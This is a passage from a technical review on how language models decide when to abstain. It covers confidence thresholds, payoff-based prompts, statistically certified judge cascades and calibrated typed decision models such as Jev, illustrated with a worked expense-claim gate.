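The third phase altered the model's internal state. The researchers took the average activity inside Gemma on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for questions where it only barely preferred one. They then added this difference to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high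 confidence cut it to 7.0%.

This is evidence of cause and effect, but the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They chose the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly encode an inclination to pick the fifth option. If so, it is less surprising that adding the difference changed how often Gemma picked that option.

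#### What happens to a threshold in the prompt

In the fourth phase, the prompt named a threshold between 0% and 100%. It told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above the threshold and otherwise choose the fifth option. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o applied a much stricter one than the prompt asked for. The researchers fitted a formula for the stated threshold T at which the model abstains half the time, given its token-probability confidence c, with both in per cent:

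T = 1.80c − 97.6.

When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer if the prompt set the threshold at only 46%. The fitted model implies that a threshold of 50% in the prompt acted like one of about 82%, and 80% acted like one of about 99%. The switch between abstaining and answering was also gradual. At 80% confidence and a stated threshold of 77%, GPT-4o should have answered, but the fitted model predicts that it would abstain about 73% of the time.

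The multiplier in the formula was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. In the second phase, the four models abstained between 27% and 82% of the time when given the same questions and prompt. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma ignored the stated threshold almost completely, abstaining on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The new prompt has nearly the same meaning, but uses "should your confidence be above" the threshold instead of "if you are more than" that confident.

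### Paying a model to abstain

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) change the payoffs instead of naming a threshold. In the prompt, they ask the model for a confidence score and offer 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also list five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they make the model give its best guess, which shows whether it was right to abstain.

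On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5-mini with no special instructions answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong but only 19% of those that would have been right. Just allowing models to say "I don't know" had much less predictable effects. GPT-5-mini then answered 29% of the questions, and a small Llama model answered 0.2%.

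Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt, I-CALM, with a user-set threshold on stated confidence that let through the same number of answers. They report that I-CALM improved the targeting of abstentions by an average of 28.7%, with gains of 78% for the small Llama model and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a loss of 8% for GPT-5-mini. For GPT-5-mini, the threshold let through fewer errors than I-CALM, 32% against 36%.

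The payoffs also imply a threshold. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one loses W and abstaining earns A, the model should answer when

p ≥ (A + W)/(R + W).

With payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.7. Zong and colleagues tried much larger payoffs on GPT-5-mini, without the principles. A model that maximised its points would have answered only when its confidence was above the implied threshold.

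| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no visible effect. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but GPT-5-mini still gave two-thirds of its right answers when abstaining would have earned it 40 times as much. The model seems to react to the mention of a generous reward for abstaining without using the payoffs to calculate whether to answer.

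### Do the findings conflict?

Wang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues each tested GPT-5-mini and found that a penalty of 100 barely changed its behavior. A reward for abstaining did change it, but RiskEval kept that reward at zero.

The results for GPT-4o and Gemma address whether a model uses its confidence, meaning that it abstains more often when it is unsure, and GPT-4o does. A model can do this and still have its threshold in the wrong place, or fail to move it when the penalty rises. RiskEval tested whether models make that adjustment.

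The instructions also gave the models different tasks. When a prompt names a threshold, the model only has to compare its confidence with that number, but when a prompt gives a penalty, the model has to calculate the threshold first. Adding the threshold to the RiskEval prompt would be an easy way to test whether this calculation is the obstacle. Kalai and colleagues propose an instruction that contains both the threshold and the penalty. None of these three studies used that wording, so RiskEval's results don't show that the proposal would fail.

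The format probably matters too. On multiple-choice questions, abstaining was a fifth option. In RiskEval, the models had to write "ABSTAIN" instead of the answer they were asked for.

Finally, RiskEval judged decisions by stated confidence alone. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence and token-probability confidence each helped predict abstention but were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. A model that acts on both will sometimes look inconsistent to a researcher who sees only one. This could explain scattered mismatches between stated confidence and decisions, but not why GPT-5-nano answered nearly everything on GPQA.

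Gemma's sensitivity to wording makes it risky to generalise from any of these prompts. Most of the models are also small or fairly old. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold, so there is no safe way to extrapolate to larger and newer models.

### A score that covers every threshold

A test at a single penalty can overrate a model whose fixed answering behavior happens to suit that penalty. The Behavioral Alignment Score, the measure by Wu and colleagues described in the background section, avoids this by averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It uses the same payoffs as Kalai and colleagues and assumes that a model with confidence s answers at every threshold up to s and abstains above it. A right answer earns 1 point at each threshold up to s, so its average score is s. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at each threshold t up to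 s, so its average score is s + ln(1 − s), the formula given earlier.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of s, the expected score is s + (1 − p)ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. When p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.34, while stating 0.95 gives 0.05. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a wrong answer stated with a confidence of 1 has an infinite penalty.

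The Behavioral Alignment Score uses only the stated confidence and the grade, so it assumes that a model will act on its confidence, which the models in RiskEval failed to do. GPT-5-nano could get a respectable score on GPQA for its calibrated confidence while answering almost every question regardless of the penalty. The score is therefore suitable for choosing a model when the user sets the threshold and applies it to the model's stated confidence. To test whether a model can decide for itself when to answer, a tester has to state each threshold in the prompt and count how often the model answers and abstains, as in an audit of behavioural calibration.

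### Should the model set the threshold?

The main argument for letting the model set the threshold is that it can consider details of a case that a fixed threshold leaves out. For example, if an expense claim mentions that the employee and their manager are already in a dispute about it, a model might sensibly pass the claim to a person even if it is certain about the policy. A model also has more options than a gate. Kalai and colleagues note that it can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. If one date in a long reply is uncertain, giving the rest may be more useful than withholding everything.

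When the researchers looked inside Gemma, they found no sign that its decisions to abstain used any information about correctness beyond what the two confidence scores already captured, although the internal signals described earlier suggest that some such information exists.

The main argument against letting the model decide is that the company has less control over the threshold. A company that wants a threshold of 0.975 can write that number in its program, and the gate will apply it to every claim. If it writes the number in a prompt instead, the model may apply a stricter, looser or unrelated threshold, depending on the model and the phrasing. The company would need to run an experiment like the ones above to find out. When the switch is gradual, two employees with equally clear claims may also be treated differently, which is hard to justify to the one who has to wait.

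Letting the model decide also leaves auditors with less evidence. A gate can record the score and the threshold for every claim, so anyone can see why the program paid it. A model that decides for itself leaves only its decision and perhaps an explanation, which may not give the real reason. Auditors can still measure the error rate among its verdicts in the usual way, but to learn whether its abstentions were justified, they have to make it guess on those claims, as Zong and colleagues did.

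When the supplier updates the model, the model's confidence scores may shift. If the company set the threshold, it stays where it was, and the company can recalibrate the scores on held-out claims. When the model sets the threshold, an update can change both its confidence and the level of confidence at which it acts. The company would see only that more or fewer claims were reaching its reviewers. With no score to recalibrate, it would have to rewrite the prompt and repeat the experiment.

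It would be safer for the expense company to let the model trigger a review but not waive one. The program would escalate any claim on which the model abstains and apply its own threshold to a recalibrated score for the rest. The model could then still flag the disputed claim, and if it never abstained, every claim would still face the threshold. Each extra review would cost $5, so the company would still need to check how often the model abstains. If it abstained as often as GPT-4o did in the four-phase study, more than half of the claims would go to a person before the program applied its threshold.

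## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee: language models as judges

A company that applies its own threshold to every claim still has to choose that threshold, usually from a few hundred labelled claims. A threshold that meets its target on those claims may miss it on new ones, and statistical methods can account for that risk. Researchers have applied several of these methods to language models that act as judges, comparing or marking the answers of other models. A developer may need a million verdicts from such a judge but can afford to have people check only a few hundred.

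### A judge that can pass on a case

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models predict which of two chatbot answers or summaries people would prefer. The user chooses how often accepted verdicts must agree with human judges, such as 85% of the time, and how sure they want to be of reaching that rate, such as 90%. The method then finds a threshold, and the model abstains on any case that scores below it.

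Jung and colleagues call their confidence score "simulated annotators". The prompt contains five comparisons and one person's choices, and the model predicts what that person would choose in a new comparison. The program repeats this with examples from four other people and averages the five predicted probabilities. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the verdict is A, with a confidence score of 0.75.

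On chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's simulated annotators had an ECE of 0.095 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.723, compared with 0.217 and 0.642 for the probability the model assigned to its verdict without examples. When the researchers replaced the people's choices in the examples with random ones, the figures were 0.113 and 0.705. So on this dataset, most of the improvement came from adding examples and averaging, and little from imitating real people.

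A simpler score has since done better than simulated annotators. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ask the judge to compare the two answers twice, once in each order, and average the probabilities. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, and averaging pulls the score towards 0.5 when the order changes the verdict. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the area under the ROC curve on real chatbot conversations was 0.744, against 0.608 for simulated annotators. The method also needs two model calls instead of five. Verbalised confidence was no better than chance for any of the four models they tested, with areas between 0.45 and 0.50.

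### Bounding the error at one threshold

The guarantee comes from how the threshold is chosen, so it holds however good or bad the scores are. Bad scores only reduce the number of cases the gate accepts.

Suppose the expense company fixes a threshold in advance and applies it to labelled claims that it has kept out of training. The gate accepts n of them, and k of those verdicts are wrong. If the true error rate among accepted claims is R, the chance of seeing no errors at all is

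(1 − R)^n.

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, from a 1934 paper, is the highest error rate R at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is at least δ. The company sets δ as the risk it will tolerate of the guarantee being wrong. If the limit is below the company's target error rate, the company can certify the threshold.

Take a target of 5% and a δ of 0.05, which means 95% confidence. If the true error rate were 5%, 59 accepted claims would contain no errors with probability 0.95^59, or 0.0485. That is just under 0.05, so 59 accepted claims without an error are enough, and 58 are not. If one claim is wrong, the relevant probability is

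0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1),

which first falls below 0.05 at n = 93. With two errors the company needs 124 accepted claims. A gate with 50% coverage needs about twice as many labelled claims, because only half of them get through.

A good gate can easily fail the smallest of these tests. A gate with a true error rate of 1% has a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 claims, a 76% chance of making at most one in 93, and an 87% chance of making at most two in 124. A gate with a true error rate of 4% also meets the target, but it passes the 59-claim test only 9% of the time. The company should choose the size of the test beforehand, because adding claims until the gate passes makes it more likely to pass by luck.

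### Correcting for many attempts

Trying many thresholds creates the same problem. Suppose a company tests 20 thresholds, all with true error rates slightly above 5%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so the risk is lower, but still more than 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at a δ of 0.0025, and the minimum number of error-free claims rises from 59 to 117. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a binary search to test fewer thresholds, only about ten for 1,000 cases.

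Jung and colleagues avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests. They start with the strictest threshold, work down, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many thresholds come after it. The method, called fixed-sequence testing, works only if the company chooses the order without looking at which verdicts were right. The sequence also has to start at a threshold that accepts at least 59 cases, because with fewer the first test can't pass at these settings and the search would end immediately.

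Suppose the 1,000 expense claims from the background section are the company's labelled data. With a target of 5% and a δ of 0.05, the tests come out like this:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | Certified |
| 0.95 | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 2.8% | Certified |
| 0.85 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 6.5% | Fails |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | – | Not tested |

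Requiring the guarantee reduces coverage from 80% to 60%. At a threshold of 0.85, the observed error rate exactly meets the target, but the true rate could easily be higher.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general method. For each possible setting of a system, whether one threshold or several, the user tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target. The user runs these tests on held-out data, either correcting for multiple testing or following a fixed order. The user may then adopt any setting for which the test rejects the hypothesis, and can choose among those settings with the same data. In the expense example, the certified thresholds cost $3,500 (0.99) and $4,000 (0.95), so the company should use 0.99 even though 0.95 has higher coverage. Since the tests need only scores and labels, they work for any model, including the typed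 decision models in the next section.

The correction for searching over thresholds is easy to leave out. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge of factual answers with two thresholds. If the judge's confidence from memory falls below the first, it searches the web and judges again, and the second threshold applies to the new verdict. The paper proves a guarantee for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But its main procedure picks the pair with the highest coverage among those that pass, without correcting for the search, so the proof doesn't cover that pair. The paper reports a corrected version separately. The correction need not make the guarantee impractical. With 100 candidates for each threshold there are 10,000 pairs, and at the 5% target the minimum number of error-free cases would rise from 59 to 238.

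### What the cascade achieved

Jung and colleagues also used the method to save money. Their cascade starts with a small model, Mistral-7B, and sends cases where its confidence is too low to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is too low as well, the cascade abstains. Each judge has its own threshold, chosen using only the labelled cases that the earlier judges sent on. The procedure divides δ equally among the three judges, so the chance that any of them has a bad threshold stays below δ.

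They tested the cascade on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using 500 labelled comparisons, a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 0.1. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accepting every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled data | 60.9% | 54.4% |
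| Cascade with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold of 0.85 would give at least 85% agreement if the scores were calibrated, but it almost never did. Choosing a threshold from labelled data without a margin for sampling error met the target about half the time, as expected. The cascade met the target in 91% of the splits, consistent with its guarantee of at least 90%, and GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the accepted cases. On summaries with a target of 90%, coverage was 55.7%.

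Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many annotators the program simulates. With five, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. For a target of 80%, a cascade with one annotator cost 0.22 times as much as GPT-4 and covered 77.6% of cases. These figures count only payments to OpenAI, not the cost of running Mistral-7B or of paying people to judge the remaining cases.

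Those remaining cases are hard for people too. In a sample where several people judged each case, an average of 90% agreed with the majority on cases the cascade accepted, compared with 82% on cases where it abstained. A single reviewer who is sent one of the abstained cases is therefore less likely to give the answer most people would.

All three judges are now old. The statistical argument also applies to newer models, but the coverage and cost figures don't, so a company would have to measure its own.

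### A guarantee on average

The methods above promise that, with probability 1 − δ, the company ends up with a threshold that meets its target. Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise, about an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assign each labelled case a loss between 0 and 1 and choose the most lenient threshold at which

(total loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

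where n is now the number of labelled cases, accepted or not, and α is the target. The added 1 stands for the next case, assumed to be as bad as possible. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this expectation runs over the draw of the labelled data as well as the new case. If many companies followed the procedure, their average loss would meet the target, but some of them would have bad luck with their labelled data and exceed it.

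The method requires a loss that never rises when the threshold gets stricter. "Accepted and wrong" qualifies if the company counts it over all claims. At a threshold of 0.85, the expense data give 41/1,001, or 4.1%, which passes. The guarantee then covers the share of all claims that the gate wrongly accepts, which is much like AWS's soundness figure. A gate that accepted a tenth of the claims and was wrong on 40% of those would also pass. Selective risk doesn't qualify because it can rise when a stricter threshold removes right verdicts and leaves the wrong ones.

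SCOPE adapts conformal risk control to selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. Each accepted error adds 1 − α to a total, where α is the target error rate, and each accepted correct verdict subtracts α. A threshold qualifies if the total is −1 or lower. With a 5% target, this requires at least 20 accepted cases if none is an error, or 40 if one is, compared with 59 and 93 under the Clopper–Pearson limit. Because the total can rise and fall as the threshold changes, the guarantee for basic conformal risk control doesn't apply, and SCOPE relies on Badshah and colleagues' own proof.

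In their tests with a 10% target, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and coverage on Chatbot Arena ranged from 43% for the smallest model to 58% for the largest. With an average so close to the target, many individual splits probably exceeded it. That may be acceptable for a supplier that recalibrates often for many customers. The expense company sets its threshold once and keeps it, so the stronger guarantee is worth the extra labelled claims.

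### Eleven small models and their certificates

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested how much a gate could automate if its only score was verbalised confidence. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered school science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. Shen used 200 labelled questions of each kind to choose a threshold.

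Shen proves that recalibration with a curve that always rises can't improve the trade-off between coverage and error, as the background section explains. The paper also proves a limit on temperature scaling. When an answer has a single confidence score, a higher temperature pulls the score towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, temperature scaling therefore can't reduce its ECE below 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the misconception questions, so its minimum was 0.276, and the best temperature gave 0.283. Platt scaling can also shift scores downwards, and it reduced the ECE to 0.060. But the model's confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.48.

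Shen then looked for thresholds with a certified error rate of at most 20%, at 95% confidence, with a correction for the number of thresholds tried. Only two of the eleven models earned any certified coverage:

| Model | Questions | Certified coverage | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

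With a limit of 10%, no model was certified for either kind of question. This is partly because the models' confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well (the area under the ROC curve never exceeded 0.66), and partly because 200 labelled questions are too few for this target. Even without a correction for multiple thresholds, a gate that accepted all 200 could make at most 12 errors, or 6%, and still be certified. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of about 8% on science, so it would usually fail to get a certificate even though it met the target. Gemma3-12B got no certificate even at the higher limit for which Qwen2.5-7B was certified, although it was slightly more accurate on new science questions, perhaps because it did worse on the 200 labelled ones. A missing certificate therefore means that the labelled data can't rule out an error rate above the limit, which doesn't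 prove that the model is unsafe.

### A stronger signal from cross-examination

More labelled data helps only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gets its signal from an argument between two models. One model, the prover, answers a question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The other, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover has to defend that claim or change its answer. The gate accepts an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

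With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the gate accepted answers to 77% of 198 graduate-level science questions. Of the accepted answers, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. The table also shows results for a version in which the verifier must make at least one challenge, and for agreement among eight samples from Sonnet. The last column gives the Clopper–Pearson limit at 95% confidence, calculated from the study's counts.

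| Gate accepts when | Model calls | Coverage | Accuracy | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer survives the argument | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 21% |
| The answer survives at least one challenge | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 16% |
| All eight samples agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 13% |
| The answer passes both of the last two tests | About 14 | 54% | 96.3% | 8% |

Agreement was more accurate than either argument, so the main advantage of using the argument alone is that it takes fewer calls. The combination works well because the methods catch different mistakes. Adding the argument stopped eight of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed. However, the researchers found this combination by comparing results on the same questions, so someone would have to test it on new questions before certifying it.

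The study offers no statistical guarantee, and when the verifier doesn't understand the subject, the answers it accepts can be right less often than the others. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet was right on 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted and about 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Testing on labelled data would catch Haiku's failure, because a gate that let through so many errors could not pass.

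### What a guarantee leaves open

A certified error rate is an average over all accepted cases. Suppose a gate has a 20% error rate on foreign receipts, which make up a tenth of accepted claims, and 3.3% on everything else. Its overall rate is just under the 5% target, but employees who travel abroad face four times the promised rate. Similarly, if police face matching had been held to an average false match rate, Black women could have faced a higher one. A company can certify each group separately, but it then needs at least 59 accepted cases from each.

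Jung and colleagues' guarantee also covers only agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. In one of their examples, a user asks who "Nicola Tesla" is. One chatbot calls Tesla a great electrical engineer, while the other gives a longer answer that refers to Tesla as "she" throughout. Mistral-7B and all the human judges preferred the longer answer, so the case counts as a success.

Labelling errors can cause a good gate to fail or a bad one to pass. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of correct verdicts as errors, a gate that never makes a mistake has a 30% chance of getting through 59 claims without an apparent error. If reviewers see the model's verdict first and tend to agree with it, they will miss real errors, and the company may certify a bad threshold. Reviewers should therefore label the claims without seeing the verdicts. The test data can also have faults. Shen found that the correct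 option came first in all 817 misconception questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

Finally, new cases have to resemble the labelled ones. Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the model stays the same (*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, 2026). The Clopper–Pearson methods make a slightly stronger assumption, that all cases are independent draws from the same source.

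Small changes in the data may do little harm, but a new type of question is riskier. When Jung and colleagues chose thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the cascade still met its 85% target in 91% of the splits, though coverage was only 55.4%. Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions, with a 20% error limit, to the misconception questions. All five models tested exceeded the limit, with error rates from 21% to 51%. The trained head described earlier also lost most of its coverage on new datasets, even with a newly chosen threshold.

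The guarantee no longer holds if the model version changes, even if the claims stay the same, or if an edit to the prompt changes the scores. Companies that use a model over the internet may not know when the provider updates it. Sedoc and colleagues warn that such updates could change their own results.

### Checking that the guarantee still holds

In practice, the company has to keep measuring. Reviewers already label the claims that the gate escalates, but those labels give no information about the claims it accepts, so the company also has to send a random sample of accepted claims to people who can't see the verdicts.

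At $5 a review, checking 100 accepted claims a month costs $500. If the company investigates whenever it finds six or more errors, a gate with a true error rate of 2% would trigger an investigation in about 1.5% of months, and one whose rate had risen to 10% would do so in about 94%. A smaller rise would take longer to detect. The company can also track the share of claims it escalates, which requires no labels. A sudden change in that share suggests that the claims or the model have changed, but the error rate can change even when the share is stable.

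If the alarm goes off, the company should raise the threshold or review every claim until it has enough recent labelled claims to choose a new one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that are no longer exchangeable, but a company would still need recent labels because it seldom knows in advance how its claims will change.

A planned model update is easier to handle. The correct decision on an old claim doesn't depend on the model, so the company can run its labelled claims through the new version and repeat the tests before letting it make decisions. The company should regularly replace some of those claims, because they no longer count as held-out data if it keeps adjusting prompts to improve results on them.

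## Models built to return a probability: Jev and its rivals

Most of the confidence scores described so far come from models built to write text, and a program has to extract them. A typed decision model takes a document and a question with a fixed list of options, and returns only a probability for each option. TypeSafe AI introduced this kind of service in September 2026 with a model called Jev. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity soon offered their own, and other developers released open versions.

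### What the caller sends and what comes back

For the expense gate, the program would send the claim, the receipt and the policy, and ask which of two options applies. Each option has a short name, such as "within", and a description of when it applies. The model might return 0.94 for "within" and 0.06 for "outside". The program then compares 0.94 with a threshold the company has chosen. The company also sets the threshold for Amazon's check, but that score measures agreement about a translation, while this one applies to the verdict itself.

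*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of question: yes or no, a choice among up to 255 options, and a rating on a scale of 2 to 10 levels. One request can contain several questions, and the model answers them all in a single pass, which makes it fast and cheap. On office tasks, Rafe and Das measured a median of 138 milliseconds per request and a price of less than one US cent per thousand decisions.

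TypeSafe sells Jev mainly on the claim that its probabilities are calibrated, so that software can apply thresholds and costs to them. But the company has not disclosed which underlying model Jev uses, how it turns that model's output into probabilities, what temperature it applies or what data it was trained on. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a test's questions were in Jev's training data. According to Sharma and colleagues, TypeSafe's own evaluation compares Jev with the average of two leading language models instead of with known correct answers. That would show whether Jev agrees with those models, but not how often answers scored at 0.9 are correct.

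OpenAI's Decisions API, a public beta, works in much the same way. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it runs a model named gpt-6-luna and returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, along with a separate confidence field. A developer has to know which number the threshold applies to. Yao and colleagues used the probability of the top option. The name gpt-6-luna has no version number, so a company that has certified a threshold may not notice when OpenAI changes the model. Customers can request a particular version of Jev, although Rafe and Das warn that this can't prevent unannounced changes.

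### Calibrated on some tasks and not on others

Rafe and Das sent the same requests to Jev, seven open decision models and four general language models. One set of tasks contained 2,000 decisions from office workflows, such as processing invoices and security incidents. Another contained 800 requests to a virtual assistant, of which 600 each belonged to one of 150 categories and 200 belonged to none. The third came from social science and included judging whether a discussion between Wikipedia editors would turn into a personal attack.

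Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.033 on the workflows and 0.032 on the assistant requests, which supports TypeSafe's claim. On the social-science tasks it was 0.251. Jev's confidence scores on those tasks must have been mostly too high, because Jev was right only 50% to 66% of the time, and the top score on a yes-or-no question can't be below 0.5.

Temperature scaling, fitted separately to each social-science task, reduced the overall error from 0.251 to 0.038, but it didn't produce a useful gate. For every decision model, at least a fifth of the most confident tenth of its answers were still wrong. On most of these tasks, no model could tell the classes apart well, so its confidence scores were based on little information.

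Jev's confidence scores were usually too low in the Typedbench tests. Sharma and colleagues built these tests with programs that generate new documents and work out the correct answers from explicit rules, so the models can't have seen the test items. Jev was underconfident on every question in the main calibration test, although its scores separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as any other model's did. In another test, it was overconfident about whether a prompt had a harmful purpose.

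Underconfidence can cause expensive mistakes even when nobody applies a minimum score. Suppose missing an urgent support ticket costs $200 and rushing an ordinary one costs $50. The cheapest policy is to rush a ticket if its chance of being urgent is at least 0.2. If the true chance is 0.1 but the model spreads its probabilities too evenly and returns 0.25, the program rushes the ticket needlessly. Sharma and colleagues found that when the two kinds of error had different costs, using Jev's probabilities to choose the cheapest action could cost more than taking its top answer.

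Jev could also be overconfident. When the researchers removed a line from a ticket so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave the level it rated more likely an average probability of 0.89. A well-calibrated model would have given each about 0.5, and the open Kev models came closer to that.

### What the gate accepts

For the assistant requests, Rafe and Das chose a threshold on held-out data, aiming for a 5% error rate. Jev's gate accepted 93% of the requests that belonged to a category, and 4.9% of those were wrong. The upper limit on the error rate was 6.6%, so the gate could easily have missed the 5% target.

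They then used Learn then Test, described in the previous section, to guarantee with 90% confidence that the error rate was at most 5%. Coverage fell to 53%, and only 0.9% of the accepted answers were wrong. The error rate was so far below the target partly because the researchers tested 50 thresholds and corrected for all of them. With that correction, a threshold must accept at least 122 labelled cases to pass, even if none is wrong. Fixed-sequence testing would reduce this minimum to 45.

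At the expense company's prices, the stricter, guaranteed threshold would also be the better choice. Over 1,000 requests, it would save $2,640 in reviews and let through errors costing about $950. The looser threshold would save $4,650 in reviews but let through errors costing about $9,100.

On the workflows, the same procedure without a guarantee accepted only 17% of decisions, and 5.8% of those were wrong. With the guarantee, coverage was 8%. Jev's ECE was almost the same on both sets of tasks, so a company that looked only at calibration would not have expected coverage to differ so much between them. Jev was right on 73% of the workflow decisions and 91% of the assistant requests, so a calibrated score has to be lower on average for the workflows.

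Some of the workflow "errors" may not be errors. The reference answers came from a small language model, and when that model answered again, it matched its earlier answers only 73.5% of the time. A 5% error target is very hard to meet when the reference answers are that unstable.

### When no option is right

A virtual assistant that handles bank transfers and card payments will sometimes get a question about the weather. Rafe and Das included 200 out-of-scope requests like this. Jev generally gave them lower scores than ordinary requests, and the area under the ROC curve for separating the two groups was 0.921. But the threshold chosen for a 5% error rate on ordinary requests let through 31% of the out-of-scope ones.

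Suppose 200 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope. At the rates Rafe and Das measured for this gate, it would accept about 736 ordinary requests, including 35 errors, and 62 out-of-scope requests that it should have rejected. About 12% of all accepted requests would then be errors, more than twice the target.

With an explicit "out of scope" option and a new threshold, the gate let through fewer out-of-scope requests (19.5%) and still passed 92.5% of ordinary requests to a category. Jev chose the new option for 58.5% of out-of-scope requests and only 0.3% of ordinary ones, so the option did little harm. Several open models rarely chose it.

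Kev-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, accepted only 1.5% of the out-of-scope requests even without the extra option, but it also accepted only 61% of the ordinary ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm it does to send a request to the wrong place and how much work it takes to have a person read it.

In *SO-Arena*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect that the right answer is missing. They showed each question twice, once with the correct option and once without it, and recorded the probability the model gave to none of the options being correct. The models' ability to tell the two versions apart ranged from near chance to fairly good, and had little to do with their accuracy on ordinary questions. Jev did better on this test than the four most accurate decision models. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that a model will reject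 a question when none of the options is suitable, so a company would need to test this directly.

### Names, wording and the number of options

The names given to the answer options can change the score. Rafe and Das took yes-or-no questions and swapped the names, so that "yes" was attached to the description that meant no, and the reverse. They kept the descriptions and their order the same. About half of Jev's answers on the workflow questions flipped (50.5%), compared with 1.3% when the researchers repeated a request unchanged. The swap would have made no difference if Jev had followed the descriptions. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.89 to 0.31. A value below 0.5 means that the scores tended to rank the wrong answers higher.

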